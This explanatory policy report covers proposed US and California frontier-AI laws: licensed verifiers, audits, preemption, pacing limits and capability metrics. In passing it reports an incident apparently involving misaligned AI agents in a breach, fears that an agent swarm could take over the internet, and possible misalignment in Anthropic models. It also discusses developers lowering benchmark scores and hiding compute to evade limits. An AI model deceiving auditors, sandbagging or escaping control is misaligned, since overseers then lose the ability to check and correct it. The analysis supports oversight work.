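The idea goes back to the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies should not simply regulate themselves. Under their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and every AI company must hire one. For example, a government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. One regulator might inspect the software while another monitored cars on the road. Regulators would compete for clients on price and method, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

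California has enacted what appear to be the first laws of this kind, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Such a defence encourages companies to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors, with rules against conflicts of interest.

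### Which developers the July bill covers

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier have all the duties of those in the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
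| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor each year to check compliance; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending over three years | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

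A developer must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to reach a higher tier, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest one. It would not have to publish reports on its models, since those are due only when a company makes a model available to others. It would have to send the government little more than incident reports, however capable its internal models were.

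A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and so could not extend the law to cheaper models that gain dangerous capabilities as algorithms improve.

### What a verifier would assess

Like California's SB 53, the annual audit of large developers is concerned only with whether a company followed its own plan. An IVO would also judge whether the plan was adequate, along with the company's governance, its monitoring and its response to known risks. The test is whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In symbols, a model passes if

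B > p × H,

where B is the benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do. Take a model that would bring $50 billion of benefits and might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If p is 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. If p is 1 per cent, the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

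The standard could also excuse a company for neglecting cheap precautions. If the expected harm were $40 billion and a $1 billion safeguard would halve it, the company should buy the safeguard. Shavell's formula, which minimises the combined cost of care and accidents, would require this, but the bill's standard would not, because $50 billion already exceeds $40 billion.

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the IVO could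 keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice.

The developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it. For the annual compliance audits, the bill forbids fees that depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the under secretary.

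An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the under secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not edit them first. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would then give its opinion on whether the response was adequate. If new evidence overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have to file another report within seven days. The under secretary could see the unredacted reports and order extra assessments at any time, and the public would get a redacted version.

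The bill does not clearly require the developer to fix the problems the IVO finds. A company that failed to respond would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but one that responded inadequately might face only a critical opinion in a government file. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted independent verification, supports the bill but asks Congress to let the government push companies to close known gaps early, not only once a catastrophe is imminent.

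### The emergency power

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, and would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, renewable only on fresh findings. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years. Orders would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on the blocked model's outputs, so a company could not evade an order through distillation.

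The June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered that whole period. Under the bill, Anthropic would have learned what risk officials saw and what would persuade them to lift the order. But it could have asked a court to suspend the order only on constitutional grounds, because judges could otherwise review only final orders. Anthropic could also have requested a hearing inside the Commerce Department, which would have had 30 days to decide.

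The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid the procedure by citing a different reason. Lutnick's letter about Fable relied on an unexplained security concern, and the government could argue that such a concern was not an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Preemption and Trahan's revision

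The bill's treatment of state law has changed twice. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the sponsors' first draft, from June, which would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. The July bill had no time limit but was narrower, barring states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the July bill was meant to displace. That bill would also have blocked the state-licensed evaluators that California's officials later recommended, though apparently not their emergency shutdown power, which falls outside those three areas.

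The July version would have overridden state laws as soon as the president signed it, but given developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for audits, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Its statement appears among the endorsements in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office.

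On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the revision also widens incident reporting and adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. It keeps the IVOs. California's defenders can support this version, but Hashim and colleagues note that it sets no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte, Trahan's Republican partner, has so far not put his name to it.

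Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that someone would have to decide which state laws are weaker. SB 53 is weaker than the July duties on incident reporting, because it usually gives developers 15 days to report instead of 72 hours. It is stronger on whistleblowers, whom it protects from retaliation. It also requires a safety framework from some companies that spend too little to count as large developers under the federal bill. If courts compared whole laws, they would have to weigh these differences, but if they compared individual provisions, developers would have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

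Industry wants to avoid such a mixture. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel on 1 December that the aim should be one harmonised national approach, and that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The small-business argument is strong when applied to state laws on chatbots or hiring software, but much weaker for frontier safety laws, because few small businesses train models with 10^26 operations.

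Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. If a federal law did this, the dispute over preemption would matter much less, because states would have little left to add.

### How much access an auditor needs

An audit's conclusions depend on what the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, therefore proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. They might conclude that a model's published test results are consistent with the records they saw. At the second, they see more confidential material and study the whole company, so they could also judge whether managers follow their own rules and control internal use. The higher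 levels move towards continuous checking, and the highest is meant to be reliable even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

METR's October review of Anthropic, which relied on a single company report, would be near the bottom of this scale. An IVO could rank higher because the bill entitles it to access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request, but it would have to know what to request. Two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the test that led to it. An outside auditor who visited twice a year would probably not have known about the alert.

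Evaluators with the same access as an employee could read internal messages, watch training runs and hear colleagues' concerns without having to request specific files. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to host outside evaluators. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican, would require companies to host evaluators from the government. Hashim and colleagues report that these evaluators would test models against government standards before both internal and public deployment. Companies would no longer choose their evaluators, and the government would not have to wait for a private auditing industry to form, but it would have to recruit the experts itself.

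Inspectors working inside a company can still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades run from its London office, although its main US regulator had about 65 examiners working at the bank. Evaluators who spend years beside a company's staff may also adopt the staff's views, so a regulator would need to rotate the evaluators.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration wants AI developers to be audited without a law requiring it. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the president that included safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP. In December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the 31st to hire the external auditors.

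President Trump has encouraged the AI industry to regulate itself. He considers AI vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also found it strange that industry leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them.

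Speed is a better argument for self-policing. If the president signed the July bill on 1 July 2027, the under secretary would have until late December to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO got its licence three months later, very large developers would have until March 2029 to hire one, and the first reports might not arrive until that autumn. Companies that keep to the accord will have auditors more than two years earlier. They can also change its terms as methods improve, without waiting for Congress.

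However, the accord gives auditors no legal right to see anything and the government no legal right to their findings. A company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could replace the auditor, or leave the accord, without breaking any law. An auditor hired in the last weeks of December will have had time to examine very little by the deadline, so meeting the deadline will show only that a company has signed a contract. The accord would be most useful as a trial. If companies let their auditors publish what access they had and what they could not check, Congress would have better evidence for writing a law.

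### Auditors who depend on their clients

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to make auditors less dependent on their clients. They studied 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who checked their pollution. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the plants then polluted less.

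The FRONTIER Act includes only part of this remedy. The under secretary could order a second assessment to check an IVO's findings, but developers would still choose their own IVOs. The pressure might be worse than in Gujarat because IVOs would have so few clients. If six developers shared four IVOs, each IVO would have one or two clients, and losing a client could put it out of business.

Hadfield and Clark answer that the government should judge private regulators by results. That works for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but not for catastrophes. Suppose a careless IVO's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one's have a 0.1 per cent chance. After ten years, the careless IVO would still have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 99 per cent for the careful one. A regulator could learn more by testing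 whether each IVO can find flaws planted in models.

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says the market will work if verifiers are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The July bill limits that accountability. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. Even then, an IVO that had followed the rules would not be liable, and no IVO would have to pay for damaged property. Some protection is reasonable, because a small firm could not insure itself against a disaster costing billions and might refuse the work. But capping an IVO's liability at, say, several years of its fees would give it a reason to be careful without exposing it to ruin.

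Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objects to the July bill's preemption and to its lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Whistleblowers matter more when the auditor depends on the company, because they can reveal what the auditor missed or chose not to report. The June draft protected AI employees who spoke out, but the July bill adopted only that draft's Commerce Department provisions. An employee could still report a critical safety incident through the bill's confidential channel, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for doing so. Trahan's revision addresses the objection to preemption.

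### Methods that do not exist yet

Fathom defends the bill mainly by arguing that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so Congress should set one public standard, let rival verifiers improve their methods and remove those whose work fails. In an endorsement that Lori Trahan's office collected, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation similarly calls the approach light-touch and more adaptable than fixed rules. If a government wrote today's biology tests into law, it would have to amend the law whenever models became too capable for them.

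The Institute for Security and Technology is more worried about vague terms. In June it criticised a different federal framework, built around compulsory CAISI tests, for leaving "severe risk" undefined. It pointed out that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in detail but leaves private firms to decide how much of it is acceptable. Two IVOs could disagree about the same developer because they valued its model's benefits differently, and the developer could then hire the more lenient one. The Institute also objected that evaluators in the CAISI framework could not block a release, and the same is true of IVOs.

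Schruers told the December panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. He suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. These bodies could help more with security and record-keeping than with misalignment or novel biological weapons.

Qualified people are also scarce, because an IVO must be independent of the AI industry and most people who understand frontier models work in it or used to. The bill lets IVOs subcontract specialised work. Congress's audit office would also report each year on whether there are enough IVOs, though reporting a shortage would not fix it.

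An under secretary who applied the licensing standard strictly might not be able to license any IVO. An applicant's plan must be adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of mitigation, but METR's reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models. Because the duty to hire an IVO starts only after the government has licensed one, requiring methods that nobody has would leave the largest developers without an IVO. The under secretary could instead license IVOs for the checks they can already do, and require every report to list the risks the IVO could not assess.

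## Proposals to limit the speed of AI development

In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress, officials in California and Anthropic's chief executive proposed regulating the rate at which AI improves. Auditors and licensing agencies, by contrast, judge one company or one model at a time. Supporters call the idea "pacing the frontier". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees its appeal but complains that nobody knows what the phrase would mean in practice.

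### The feedback loop

The proposals respond to recursive self-improvement. If AI systems help to build their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last. Suppose that one generation takes 12 months to build, and that each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The fifth would take only about 2.4 months. If the pattern never broke, infinitely many generations would arrive within

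12 / (1 − 2/3) = 36 months.

Real development can't do this, because experiments need chips and take time no matter how clever the researcher is. But an inspector who needed three months to study the fifth generation would still finish after the sixth had appeared.

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Wiblin cites evidence that AIs might be doing essentially all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027. Amodei thinks today's models cannot yet do this without people but may be able to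 soon.

### The SAFE AI Act

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three major frontier AI bills.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes legislation that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal safety standards before internal use or release. The commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would have to write safety frameworks and report incidents, and would face civil penalties for violations. States could pass stronger laws.

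The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for instance, might not have to show that OpenAI was careless. Amodei would hold companies liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, according to an extract from his second essay quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. The bill's approach would help victims who cannot see inside a developer's laboratory, but a company still could not pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets.

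The newest part of the draft, on speed, would let CAISI require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to its development of frontier models. CAISI could also require a given level of meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Because companies would specify the bounds, their effectiveness would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject lenient ones.

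The commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, the limits on growth could not begin until January 2029.

### California's cap and Amodei's waiting period

California's officials recommended that the state be able to cap the share of computing power a company gives to AIs doing AI research. The state could impose the cap if it judged the risk unacceptable. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including that share. Wiblin, who cares about the authority to set this cap more than any other in the plan, notes that incoming governor Xavier Becerra did not mention it when he welcomed the recommendations.

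Larsen and Dean (2026) worked out a broader cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a long slowdown. The cap would cover all computing used for capabilities research, whether people or AIs direct the work. Their example company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for this research and 19 per cent to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping this research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year.

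A cap on the share of computing power that a company uses for research becomes looser as the company buys more chips. Cutting that share from 64 to 15 per cent reduces the computing power used for research by a factor of about 4.3. If the company doubled its total computing power every year, the amount used for research would return to its original level in just over two years, and better algorithms would let the company do more with the same chips.

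Amodei would instead restrict what companies do with a new model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation, to apply only to companies at the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block dangerous ones.
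- Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- The government blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

An agency could substantially lengthen the waiting period. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be exempt. It also notes that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing but proposes no specific thresholds.

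A waiting period sets a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop, because a model cannot help build its successor until the wait is over, however fast development becomes. A wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six cycles a year. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, which allows 26. It has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

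The delay to dangerous capabilities could be much shorter than the total of the waits, because staff can keep working with older models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Its figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume the wait applies to every small improvement.

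| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Other research continues while the company waits to begin pre-training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that dangerous capabilities are six generations of Claude away, in which case six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks.

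### Measuring how fast AI improves

A limit on capabilities needs a measure of them. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

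P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly an hour in early 2025. In February 2026 METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, nearly four doublings in a year. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model. That range spans about four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the older rate. Much stronger models have appeared since, so a regulator could not rely on those tasks to tell them apart. The horizon also describes tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and it is measured at a 50 per cent success rate, which is too low to be much use in a worker. In the original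 study, the tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time were only about a fifth as long.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of ability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks by jointly estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. It can therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks, if the sets of benchmarks overlap enough. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

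Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch had found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The new record therefore represented

5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

of progress at once. At the same rate, the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect would bring 21 points, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

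Regulators could also measure how much AI contributes to its own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The October success rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models.

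A doubled success rate does not make research twice as fast. If agents did a fraction f of the work in no time and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would speed up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f).

This gives 1.30 for 23 per cent and 1.85 for 46 per cent, an increase of about two-fifths. Even that may be too high, since experiments still have to wait for chips. Staff also chose which tasks to hand over. If they give better agents harder work, the success rate could stay the same while the agents contribute more.

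Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen steadily. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

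The two statements may both be true. Google released several models between them, and AI could also have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed as easy improvements ran out. To measure AI's contribution, a regulator must therefore estimate how fast a company would have moved without it, which nobody can observe. The Straits Times reports that METR attempted a similar estimate for Anthropic and found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

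### How the measure decides the verdict

Suppose a law limited growth on Epoch's index to 14 points a year, and a developer finished a model that scored 174. In this invented example, the industry's record was 161 a year ago and reached 169 two months ago. The developer's previous model scored 166 eight months ago.

| Baseline | Gain | Yearly rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current record | 5 points in 2 months | 30 points | Too fast |
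| The record a year ago | 13 points in 12 months | 13 points | Within the limit |
| The developer's last model | 8 points in 8 months | 12 points | Within the limit |

AI progress jumps when new models are released, so a speed limit measured over short periods would forbid many record-breaking releases even if the long-run trend never changed. A limit measured over a whole year would permit a sudden burst of progress after a few slow months, and people worried about self-improvement most want to prevent such bursts.

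The choice of baseline also affects competition. If the law compared each company's new model with its own last one, a trailing company whose score rose from 150 to 168 in a year would break the limit without advancing the frontier, and the law would preserve the leaders' advantage. Comparing new models with the industry's record would let trailing companies catch up, but one company's release could use up the increase allowed for the whole industry.

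Using a different index could change whether the model is allowed. Suppose the same model's time horizon had grown from 10 to 80 hours in a year, doubling every four months. A limit of one doubling every seven months would forbid the model, although it passed two of the three comparisons above. A limit measured in hours would be even stranger, because going from 70 to 80 hours would count as ten times the progress of going from 1 to 2.

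Random error also makes measured gains uncertain. If each index score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the true size of a measured 5-point gain could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 9.2 points, or three weeks to eight months of progress. A regulator could reasonably examine a model because of such a gain, but would find it hard to defend a heavy fine in court on that evidence.

### Getting round a limit

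Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but a limit on capabilities would give them a reason to score low until the regulator had finished measuring. They could lower a model's scores by testing it before its post-training was complete or by giving it poor tools. Evaluators inside the company would make this harder, as would a rule requiring developers to report the best result they have obtained by any method.

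Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which gives companies an incentive to improve models in small steps. If "significantly" meant 3 points on Epoch's index, a company could make five improvements of 2.9 points each, which adds up to more than a year's progress, without ever having to wait. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

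Limits on inputs to AI development depend on how the law defines those inputs. Wiblin warns that California must define AI research so that companies cannot avoid the rules by calling it something else. If an agent designs and runs 100 experiments and an employee chooses the best result, lawmakers would have to decide whether an AI did the research. Companies could also meet a requirement for human oversight with very little review. For example, an engineer who approves 500 code changes in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each.

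Companies could evade every kind of limit on inputs by hiding some of their computing. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this includes the waiting period, because a company could use its new model for forbidden research on unmonitored chips. Before governments try anything more ambitious, he wants auditors to verify regular reports on how companies use their computing power.

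Small gaps in those reports could matter. If a company had a million H100 chips and auditors could account for 97 per cent of them, the company could use the other 30,000 to repeat the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in about six weeks. The resulting model would no longer be at the frontier, but the same chips could run many copies of an AI system that does research.

Amodei's preference for capability thresholds avoids some of this accounting, but it brings back the problem of proving that a model is safe. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that regulators under commercial pressure would probably approve weak cases. Westover also thinks that blocking such models may come too late, just as a driver who brakes only near a cliff may find that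 the brakes are weaker than expected. A cap on computing does not require anyone to know how close the danger is, but it also slows harmless research.

### Rivals at home and abroad

American developers cannot easily agree among themselves to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output, which antitrust law forbids. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff, whereas a law would bind all the companies at once. Amodei called his own six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

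A US limit on the speed of AI development would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies. If the pace of American progress halved and the Chinese pace stayed the same, a lead of 6.5 months would disappear in 13 months.

But Chinese progress would probably slow too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. Limits on computing would also set American companies back less than the size of the cut suggests, because each step up in capability takes many times more computing than the last. If a step took ten times as much, a company that gave up half its research computing would fall back by about 0.3 of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would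 reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. It expects longer delays before release to preserve more of the lead, though they would not slow development inside the companies.

This argument supports a slowdown of months, but Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume the research as slowly as the competition allowed.

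### Power over the pace

A regulator that could set the speed of AI development would have more influence over the industry than one that approved individual models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam expects the large companies to write the rules and shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

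The proposals would apply to very few companies, which protects start-ups but makes it easier for officials to favour or punish a particular company. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which took Fable 5 offline in June without publishing its evidence. An official who disliked a company could give it a stricter bound than its rivals and cite a confidential forecast. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring one published formula for every company and letting courts review any exception. However, companies could game a formula more easily, and CAISI would need some discretion to respond when they did.

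Others suspect that Anthropic does not want a strong regulator. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock wrote on X that people should judge the company by its actions. He said the only federal bill it had promoted was its narrow draft from October, which contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. Anthropic could answer him by publicly supporting a bill that includes a waiting period.

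American voters seem more open to slowing AI development than President Trump is. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. CNA reports that Trump has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces".

### A ban, or measurement first

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing down is not enough. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulations. Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

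Critics argue that a speed limit would delay a dangerous system but not prevent it. A delay helps only if people use the time to make the system safe, and nobody can promise that they will succeed. Amodei himself said last year that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP. In the critics' view, building AI more slowly would not by itself make that risk acceptable.

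Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could do great good, such as curing diseases. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Leicht thinks it would be a mistake to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position.

A ban would still require measuring what AI can do. AI already surpasses people at some intellectual work, including parts of mathematics, but remains worse at other kinds, so a court would need to know which abilities count and how many a model must have to be banned. The temporary pause would be easier to enforce than a speed limit, because inspectors would only need to find large training runs, not decide whether each one was too large. But developers could still improve existing models through post-training and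 better tools unless the pause covered those too.

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would start by measuring how well AI systems research and develop later models on their own. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track this ability and require federal tests before release to cover it directly. Evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures, such as how much work AI completes without human review and how the company estimated this. According to the announcement from Whitesides's office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the government has no reliable way to see how fast these internal capabilities are growing.

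The bill would not limit the speed of AI development, so it would do little to help if self-improvement sped up sharply next summer. But it could show whether OpenAI's and Google's figures differ because the companies are developing at different speeds or because they count different things. It would also give regulators a record of normal progress for judging a later speed limit. Its main weakness is that it adds transparency to voluntary testing agreements, so a developer could avoid sharing its figures by declining to sign one.
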